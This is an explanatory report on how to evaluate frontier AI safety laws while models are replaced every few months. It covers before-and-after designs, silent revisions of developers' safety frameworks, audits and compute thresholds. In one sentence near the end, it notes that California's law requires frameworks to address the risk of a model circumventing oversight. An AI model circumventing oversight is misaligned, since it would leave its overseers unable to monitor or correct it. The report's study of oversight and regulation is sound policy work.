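# Evaluating AI regulation before and after it takes effect when models change every few months

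## What a before-and-after evaluation needs, and how fast AI models change

A before-and-after evaluation estimates what a law has changed by comparing conditions before and after it took effect. Governments use the method for speed limits, product standards and pollution rules. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of these laws require developers to publish how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report serious incidents. Only measurement can show whether these duties change what companies do and whether those changes make anyone safer.

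The measurement is difficult because developers replace frontier models every few months. This model turnover means that many of the systems an evaluator examined before a law took effect have successors by the time the evaluator can examine the law's effects.

### Baseline, counterfactual and confounding

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on its main road on 1 January. The road had 40 injury accidents in the year before and 28 in the year after, a drop of 12. The baseline is 40, the number measured before the new limit could have affected it.

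But the town council wants to know how many accidents the lower limit prevented. To find out, it has to compare the 28 accidents with the counterfactual, which is the number the same road would have had that year under the old limit. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the town did lower the limit, so the evaluator has to estimate it. Now suppose that fuel prices also rose sharply in January and people drove less. Part of the drop in accidents then came from the fuel price. An evaluator who credits the limit with the whole drop of 12 accidents has mixed its effect with that of something else that changed at the same time, a problem known as confounding.

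Evaluators commonly use two designs to estimate the counterfactual. An interrupted time series projects the trend in earlier measurements forward. Suppose the road had 46, 44, 42 and 40 accidents in the four years before the change. The evaluator projects 38 for the following year and attributes the shortfall of 10 accidents to the law. This excludes the improvement that was already under way from the estimate. The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the law, and therefore that nothing else affecting accidents changed at the same time. In the example, the fuel price also changed, so the estimate of 10 is too high. The design also requires the police to count accidents the same way throughout.

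Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group. A second town nearby kept its old speed limit and had the same rise in fuel prices. Its accidents fell from 50 to 44. The evaluator subtracts this fall of 6 from the first town's fall of 12 and concludes that the limit prevented 6 accidents. This assumes that, without the law, accidents in both towns would have changed by the same amount, and that the law did not affect the second town. If drivers who dislike the new limit switch to a route through the second town, accidents there go up, and the subtraction overstates the limit's benefit. Such an effect on people or places that the law does not bind is called a spillover.

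So the estimated effect for the same road is 12, 10 or 6 accidents, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the missing year. In practice, evaluators use regression for both designs, which lets them adjust for other known influences but still relies on the same assumptions.

The release of a new AI model can confound a before-and-after evaluation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. If a law on AI and cybersecurity had begun to apply on 1 June, a time series of disclosures would have shown a very large jump in the law's first month, even if the law had no effect. It would also be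 hard to tell whether the jump was good or bad, because Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs, so a rise in disclosures may mean that software is becoming safer.

### Why slower technology made the task easier

Both designs work best when the thing under study stays in place while the law changes around it. Older industries often met that condition.

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The British regulations that followed in 1992 required the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case, a document describing the major hazards and how the operator controlled them, and to have the regulator accept it. The rules covered existing installations as well as new ones, and these installations stayed in service for decades around the change. An evaluator could therefore compare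 gas leaks, fires or injuries on one platform some years before the rules with those some years after, while the platform and its surroundings stayed largely the same.

The comparison still had weak points, because platforms age, operators replace equipment, and output declines as a field empties. A baseline that includes 1988 also makes almost any later year look like a success, since disasters on that scale are rare with or without new rules. But the physical changes were slow enough for an evaluator to follow, and a long series of annual figures showed how unusual a single year was.

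Cars change faster than oil platforms, and evaluators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, used the annual model change in their work. When a standard requires new equipment, they compare cars from the last model year without it with cars from the first model year that has it. For example, the federal standard required a third brake light, mounted high in the middle of the rear window, on new cars from the 1986 model year. A 1985 car and a 1986 car of the same make were often nearly identical apart from that light. Both remained on the road for ten years or more, in the same traffic and weather, and crash records accumulated for both.

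This design needs its own corrections, because the 1985 car is always a year older, older cars crash at different rates, and some manufacturers fit equipment before they have to. It is workable because little else changes from one model year to the next and the old cars stay in use beside the new ones long enough to count rare events, two conditions that frontier AI models rarely meet.

### How fast AI models change

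Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch used the index to identify the top-scoring model at each point since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

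The seven-week figure slightly overstates the pace because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, and some of the gaps are smaller than the margin of error. Several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Epoch AI also reconstructs the ranking from today's scores, which shift a little whenever it adds tests or models.

More importantly, the ranking covers all companies, while an evaluator of a law mostly needs to know how often one company replaces its own main model. Epoch AI's release dates allow a rough estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 13 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at intervals of 98, 28, 84 and 49 days. Anthropic released six versions of its Opus model between 22 May 2025 and 28 May 2026, an average of one every ten to eleven weeks.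 These two companies therefore replaced their main models every two to two and a half months on average.

Some new versions are similar to the previous one. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6 on the index and GPT-5.4 scores 156.2, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The differences are larger over a year. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scores 143.1, while Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 158.3, and their ranges do not overlap. An evaluator might reasonably treat neighbouring versions as one product for some purposes, but could hardly do the same for models a year apart.

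The car comparison fails even for consecutive AI models if they differ greatly in capability. An evaluator studying the brake light could take the rest of the car as given, but can't do the same with such models. California's law on frontier models began to apply on 1 January 2026. The last Opus model before that date was version 4.5, from November 2025, and the first after it was version 4.6, from February 2026. They scored 149.6 and 155.6, a difference equal to about two-fifths of the Opus line's total gain in the year to May 2026. If the later model came with stricter safeguards, the law could be the reason, but it is just as possible that Anthropic would have tightened them anyway for a more capable model.

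Developers also retire old models. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT, its consumer product, on 14 October 2026, 174 days after release, while keeping it available to developers who build their own products on it. After that date, researchers studying ChatGPT users could no longer observe them using the model, but a company's customer service software might still run on it. Models with open weights, whose developers publish the trained parameters for download, have no retirement date, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep using them. Several Chinese models in Epoch AI's data have open weights, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

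Release and retirement dates are therefore a poor substitute for data on use. An evaluator needs to know each model's monthly share of conversations, requests or customers, and should ask developers for this data when the study begins. Without it, the results give equal weight to a model that handles most of the traffic and one that a few firms still use.

### The laws and their dates

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments up to June 2026 and finds four obligations in all of them. Developers have to adopt a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models), publish at least part of it, assess the risks of each model, and reduce the risks they find. The EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

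| Law | Signed | Dates of application | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2026 for the European Commission's enforcement powers; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Basic duties for all general-purpose models; further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
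| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | As in California | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with the state, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
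| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit |

The operations in the fourth column are the arithmetic steps used to train a model. A legal cut-off based on their number is called a compute threshold. Together with the revenue test, it determines which companies are covered developers, meaning companies that have duties under a given law. The state laws count operations from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

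The third column matters most to an evaluator, and it is easy to get wrong. Illinois is the clearest case. Client notes by two law firms, Morrison Foerster and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), date the safety framework and the audits to 1 January 2028. A table in another National Law Review article gives the same date for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed Act, only the framework and the audits carry the 2028 date, so the other duties would begin with the Act itself in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine also dates whistleblower protection to 2027. The earlier date is more likely to be right for incident reports too, but anyone who plans to count them should check the signed Act first, because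 the wrong date would put a year of reports in the wrong period of the before-and-after comparison.

Some duties also depend on one another. Under the engrossed text, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments carried out under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require that framework until 2028. Transparency reports from 2027 may therefore contain less than later ones, and an improvement in 2028 would reflect the law's staggered start dates as well as any change in the companies' conduct.

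The gap between signing a law and applying it is long compared with how quickly AI models are replaced. California had the shortest gap, 94 days, and in that time OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Illinois companies have 544 days between the governor's signature and the start of the audits. At seven weeks per leading model, eleven models would hold the lead in that time. New York amended its law between signing and application. The March 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of covered developers, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A study that used the definitions in the December 2025 text would have had to start again.

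The European dates raise a different problem because newer models must comply sooner than older ones. Epoch AI dates the release of xAI's Grok 4 to 9 July 2025 and that of GPT-5 to 7 August. If both reached the EU market on those days, the rules applied to GPT-5 at once, while xAI has until August 2027 to bring Grok 4 into line. A two-year transition is generous for a product that stays in use for ten years, and it may outlast most of a frontier model's use.

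The New York and Illinois laws start on the same date. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that large developers will face overlapping duties in the two states from the beginning of 2027, with California's law already in force. If incident reporting improves that January, we couldn't tell from the date alone which state's law caused the improvement. For most purposes, evaluating the two laws together will be more realistic.

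Federal law could still change the position of all three states. Congress and the White House have considered pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, since at least 2025, but no statute has passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. On 2 December 2026 Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country still had no comprehensive federal legislation.

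The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill as introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Most of what an evaluator of the state laws would measure falls in those three areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes, and that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the new Congress.

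The original clause could leave an evaluation planned now with very little time after the laws begin to apply, perhaps only months in New York and Illinois. The revised clause would keep the state laws but could add a federal law on top of them. Illinois also lets a developer declare that it will follow a designated federal regime instead, provided the regime is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. The state will then treat that developer as compliant, so two companies in Illinois could be under different rules in the same month. A state may also rewrite its own law under pressure. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An evaluator should therefore record, month by month, which text was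 in force for each developer, along with which model was in use.

### Three problems to keep apart

Model turnover causes a moving baseline, stale data and findings about models that are no longer in use. An evaluation can have one of these problems without the others, but people who write about fast-changing technology tend to group them together as "the law is too slow".

A baseline is moving when the quantity under study was already changing before the law applied. No single "before" figure can then show the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the law. For example, developers' safety documents may have been growing longer with each release, or their models may have been getting better at refusing dangerous requests. Fresh, accurate data do not solve this problem, so the evaluator also needs several measurements from before the law and a defensible estimate of where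 the trend was heading.

Delay makes data stale. Figures that were accurate when collected describe earlier systems by the time they are analyzed, yet they are used to represent current ones. Official reporting schedules can build in this delay. Illinois has to publish its first summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2029. If incident reporting starts in 2027, the oldest incidents in that summary will be almost two years old. If the top-ranked model changes every seven weeks, about fifteen models will have held the top place since those incidents. Publishing sooner would reduce the delay but would not make the baseline more stable.

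A good estimate of a law's effect on a model that is no longer in use may not apply to the model's successors, even if the baseline was sound and the data were fresh when the analyst used them. Whether it applies depends on what the law changed. If the law led a company to set up a permanent incident team, the team will probably still be there for the next release, but a filter built for one model may disappear with that model. An evaluator who finished a study of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 13 October 2026, one day before its scheduled withdrawal, would have needed to know which kind of change the study had found.

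## Choosing what to follow over time: models, companies or safety practices

The unit of evaluation, the thing an evaluator measures repeatedly, determines how long a study can run, how many observations it will have and which legal duties it can assess. A study of GPT-5.5 has to stop when OpenAI withdraws the model, but a study of OpenAI, or of how it tests its models before release, can continue with the next version.

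### What each unit offers

Following individual model versions suits duties that arise with every release. California requires a transparency report before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before placing the model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must also go through the full risk management process before a significant update to an existing model.

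These duties produce many observations, but models are replaced so often that an evaluator can rarely measure the same version well before and well after a law begins to apply. Versions from the same company are also not independent observations, because much the same staff produce them under the same policy. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per company and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same company. If five developers each release six versions in a year and the correlation is 0.8, the divisor is 5, and the 30 versions carry about as much information as six independent ones.

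Developers last for years and are the natural unit for studying duties that apply to a whole company. California requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, and to review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). However, there are few developers to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve companies, and not every law binds all twelve. A single figure per company can also hide opposite changes, for example if a developer tests its models more thoroughly but takes longer to report incidents.

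A practice is something a developer does repeatedly, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release or reporting a serious incident. Because a practice is not tied to a particular model, an evaluator can keep measuring it when a new model replaces an old one. Testing yields one observation per release, and incident reporting yields one per incident. Both match legal duties directly. Under the EU Code, according to BCLP, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An evaluator can record how long each report took. Serious incidents may be rare, though, so there may be nothing to record in some quarters.

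For most purposes, an evaluator will want to define a few practices, record them at every release or incident, and group the records by company. This works only if what counts as each practice stays the same from one release to the next.

### Testing a principle while the software changes

Researchers in digital health had a similar problem with apps for losing weight or treating depression. They borrowed the randomised controlled trial from drug research, where the substance stays the same throughout, so they froze the app for the length of the trial. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, argue that this often makes the result useless. By the time the trial ends, phones and users' expectations have changed, and nobody would offer that version of the app. The trial also reveals defects that the researchers are not allowed to fix during it.

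A researcher in this position can keep testing a version of the app that everybody knows is faulty, or improve it without saying so and make the published record unreliable. The honest alternative is to improve the app and report the changes, but readers may then ask what the trial tested. Mohr and colleagues answer that it should test the principle behind the app, by which they mean the rules that link a set of behavioural strategies to their form in the software and to an outcome.

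Before the trial, the researchers write a principle statement that sets out what must stay the same. The article's example is MyFitnessPal, a weight-loss app. Its principle might be that setting goals, logging food and exercise, and seeing the results helps people lose weight and move more. The developers later added a barcode scanner for logging food, which would have been acceptable during a trial because it only made logging easier. They also added social networking, which would probably have spoiled the trial, since users might then have lost weight because friends were watching rather than because of the goals and logs.

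Mohr and colleagues would check whether each proposed change alters the principle statement, and whether it would offer another explanation for the trial's success if the trial succeeded. They also want each change compared with the first version of the app as well as the latest, because a series of small, harmless changes can add up to a different treatment. The researchers then document every change and the reasons for it.

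The article also sketches a statistical model of the app's effect, which in simplified form is a product of three numbers:

effect of version t = β × q<sub>t</sub> × u

Here β is the effect of the best possible version on someone who uses it fully, q<sub>t</sub> is how close version t comes to that best version, and u is how fully the person uses it. The last two lie between 0 and 1. If the best version would take off 6 kg, the current one is 70% as good and people use half of it, the expected weight loss is 6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 2.1 kg. The same product is useful for thinking about laws. If a law requiring tests before release has disappointing results, it could be because such testing does little good even at its best (a low β), because the tests suit last year's models better than this year's (a low q<sub>t</sub>), or because companies skip part of them (a low u). Each problem calls for a quite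 different amendment.

A principle statement for this practice might read: "Before each release, people with the authority to delay it test the model for an agreed list of dangerous capabilities and act on the results, to prevent the release of models with unmitigated severe risks." The test questions and tools have to change because stronger models need harder tests, but the list of capabilities, the timing, the authority to delay and the duty to act would have to stay the same.

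But in Mohr and colleagues' trials, the researchers decide which changes to allow, while under an AI law the company being evaluated decides, and it may have commercial reasons to loosen the practice. Mohr and colleagues also write that the strongest test of a principle is to withhold it from some participants, which an evaluator can't do with a law that already binds the companies in question. Their method can therefore keep a series of measurements going, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the law. It is also unclear how well the principle is preserved when the company controls its wording. The best evidence on this comes from the developers' safety frameworks.

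### How developers revised their commitments

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how the commitments in these frameworks change between versions and how much of that change a reader could learn from the developer's own account. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, nine companion documents, and whatever the developers had published about each revision, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy of the text with every edit marked). Seven developers had published at least two versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of them.

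The study counts 710 commitments in the twelve pairs. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the earlier version in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu grouped new commitments separately. A change counts as material, rather than as rewording, if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result.

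For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Often the answer was "partly". Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, and the 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months. The changelog mentions an adjustment of the "update cadence" without saying that the discussions may become rarer. Because of such cases, Zhu reports two rates:

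strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Developers published accounts of their revisions for eight of the pairs, which contain 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both, is 252 out of 392, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu leaves their 88 material changes out of both rates. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

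Zhu also found that 75% of the traced changes, 230 out of 306, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The 306 changes cover only existing commitments. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to just under half. The 230 also include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which the coding rules count as weakened. Excluding them lowers the 75% to 70%. On these counts, existing commitments mostly became looser while developers added many new ones, especially Meta, which added 57 in a single revision.

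Developers announced weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, which counts vague announcements as silence, 70% of the weakenings were silent, against 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which doesn't, the figures are 33% and 30%, so most of the gap comes from vague announcements. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write a changelog may just be more interested in what they have added.

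A model from Anthropic's Claude family assisted with the first pass of coding all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them one by one and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. To test the coding's reliability, other Claude models repeated it, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where they disagreed with the earlier codes. No other human coded any of the material, and the models used to check it were made by one of the companies in the study and followed a codebook that Zhu had written.

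These coders agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. On a sample of 33 changes, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination also moved so many changes from "silent" to "partially announced" that the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the predominance of weakening look fairly robust, but the 30% depends heavily on how a coder separates "silent" from "partially announced". Independent human coding of even a hundred changes would help considerably.

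### Anthropic's revisions and its missing texts

Anthropic's record-keeping includes both the best and some of the worst in the corpus. The company has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and redlines for five of the revisions. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the accompanying changelog and version history alone would have left two of those changes unreported.

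Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. On the strict reading, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent, even though Anthropic's account of it ran to more than 14,000 words. In that account, Anthropic explains at length why it dropped its promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind. It doesn't mention that it ended a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now have their counterpart in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

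That second document matters for evaluating the Californian law. Its section on updates closely follows the law's wording. Anthropic dated the first version 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, and issued three more by 24 July 2026. According to the changelog, the March version revised the risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk. Zhu could not check this because Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the document, including the one that was current when the law took effect.

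Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement for version 1.1 of its framework narrowed the scope of the whole document, so that it no longer covered models that merely match the frontier. Evaluators should therefore do as Zhu did and save dated copies of every text from the beginning, each with a hash (a digital fingerprint) that reveals any later alteration.

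### The split at 1 January 2026

California's Act requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). Zhu compared framework revisions from before and after the Act began to apply, one of the first such comparisons for a law on frontier models. In three pairs that developers completed before 1 January 2026, 92 of 153 material changes (60%) were silent on the strict reading. In five later pairs, 160 of 239 (67%) were.

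Zhu draws no causal conclusion from this because there are too few pairs. Even if all 392 changes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 percentage points would run from about −3 to +17. The true uncertainty is larger because the changes are not independent, since one team usually writes one account for dozens of them.

The two groups also contain different companies, as the strict counts for each developer show:

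| Developer | Silent before 1 January 2026 | Silent after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| OpenAI | 24 of 42 (57%) | no pair |
| Meta | no pair | 54 of 81 (67%) |
| Microsoft | no pair | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Naver | no pair | 17 of 24 (71%) |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both the before and after samples. Their rates moved in opposite directions, and their combined rate was 61% before and 63% after. Nearly all of the apparent rise in the total therefore comes from OpenAI leaving the sample and Meta, Microsoft and Naver joining it, rather than from companies changing their behaviour.

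DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, before the Californian law but seven weeks after the European rules began to apply to new models, so it does not clearly predate regulation. The EU Code also requires signatories to include a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and to send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

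The silent revision rate measures how often developers leave individual changes unmentioned, but the Californian Act doesn't require them to mention each change. A developer can comply by publishing a sincere justification for the new version as a whole, even if its silent revision rate stays as high as before. The rate therefore shows how little the duty to justify requires, but it can't show whether companies comply. Zhu proposes an additional duty to list each material change and its direction. If a legislature adopted this duty, the rate would directly measure compliance with it.

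### Scoring whole frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks as a whole, using 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the matter, to 100%. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

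Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because the companies are being compared with other industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The 54% figure is more useful for judging a law because it shows what companies have already been willing to promise.

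These scores could serve as a baseline because the criteria are fixed and the reasons for each score are published. A second round with the same criteria could show whether frameworks became more specific after the laws began to apply, though it would yield only twelve pairs of scores. Each score also applies to only one version of a framework. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026. The evaluator would have to score every revision, or the "before" figure might describe a text that had been replaced months before the law began to apply. It would also be better to use raters with no stake in the result, because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third.

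The score also depends on whether the rater looks beyond the framework. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Both ratings can be accurate for what they measure, but someone who used framework scores as a measure of safety would judge the two companies about equally safe and miss the gap that AI Lab Watch found.

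### Documents, conduct and practices that keep only their name

The main objection to following practices through published texts, which Stelling and colleagues raise themselves, is that a company's documents may not match what it does. For example, xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also write down less than it does in order to limit its legal exposure.

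The Californian law makes the problem worse in one respect. It requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. An evaluator might therefore measure the share of commitments that a company keeps. But a company that keeps 16 of its 20 commitments could raise its rate from 80% to 100% by deleting the four it breaks, without changing what it does. The evaluator should list the commitments during the baseline period and keep using that list after the company revises its framework.

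A practice can also keep its name while its content changes. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The second allows deployment if there is strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Meta tests before release under both versions, but the same test result can now lead to a different decision. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI development, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates". A count of the models each company tested against its thresholds would not have shown either change.

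Sometimes a rule's text stays the same but becomes less suitable as models and their uses change. Testing before release made sense when outsiders were the main users of a new model. If a developer first uses a more capable model for its own research for several months, a test just before public release comes months after first use. California's Act accounts for this by requiring the developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Evaluators may therefore have to track testing before first internal use instead of testing before release, which is a new practice and needs a new baseline.

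These cases show where the analogy with Mohr and colleagues' trials stops holding. "Testing before release" is too loose to serve as a principle unless the evaluator also records, at each release, what the tests covered, what triggered them, who carried them out, how binding they were, what the developer published, and what followed from the results. Zhu uses these six features to decide whether a change is material, and they can be applied to conduct as well as texts. The evaluator can continue the series if only the test questions change, but should mark a break and report the periods on either side separately if the consequence of a failed test changes, as it did at Meta.

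### Audits, logs and dated decisions

Independent auditors could establish what companies actually did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that they examine a developer's practices as a whole, with access to confidential material such as governance records, computing power allocation and interviews with staff. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component, such as a model, in isolation and draws conclusions about the risk from the whole organisation. For example, a model may pass its tests even though the company protects it poorly against theft.

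Their plan also allows for parts of a company changing at different speeds. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of the public interface. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse once those conditions were no longer met.

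An evaluator can check part of this from logs and dated decisions, without a full audit. California's transparency reports must give the model's release date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If the evaluator can also get the dates when testing ended and the company approved the release, it is simple to check the order of events. For example, if testing ended on 3 March, approval followed on 5 March and the model came out on 10 March, the company appears to have tested the model before releasing it. But if the log shows that engineers retrained the model on 8 March, the tests and approval were for a different version from the one customers received.

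Companies that follow the EU Code should have much of this information. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, outlines a framework under the Code with sections on record keeping, the events that trigger an update, and a changelog. Employees are another check on the official record, because they may know whether a test took place on the date in the file. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Act extends protection for whistleblowers.

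A company could still deceive an evaluator who uses this evidence. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place today's best practice at the first. At the lower levels, auditors rely largely on information from the company. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is technically or organisationally feasible yet. An evaluator can still do better than take the frameworks at face value, because a company that falsifies its logs has to make them match release dates, incident reports and what its staff remember.

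The harder problem is that the audits will start too late to provide a baseline. Illinois will not require them until 2028, so they will describe conduct under the law, and there will be no comparable audits from before it. For the earlier period, evaluators have the published frameworks and whatever internal records the companies have kept. The first auditors should therefore examine past releases as well as current ones, using dated records to reconstruct what each company tested, who approved the release and what they knew at the time. Developers can make this possible by preserving those records now, as they stood when the decisions were made.

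## Deciding which developers and models count as regulated

An evaluator who records practices and groups them by company still has to decide which companies to include. If the group is every developer the law covers, its membership can change between the baseline and the later measurement, because coverage depends mainly on how much computing goes into a developer's models. Companies can join the group, and individual models can drop out of it. The average for covered developers may then rise or fall even if no company has changed what it does.

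### How to count training compute

During training, a developer's computers adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, over and over in response to examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For a language model, engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

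Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. With that many tokens, a model with 400 billion parameters would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

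Someone who doesn't know the number of parameters can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

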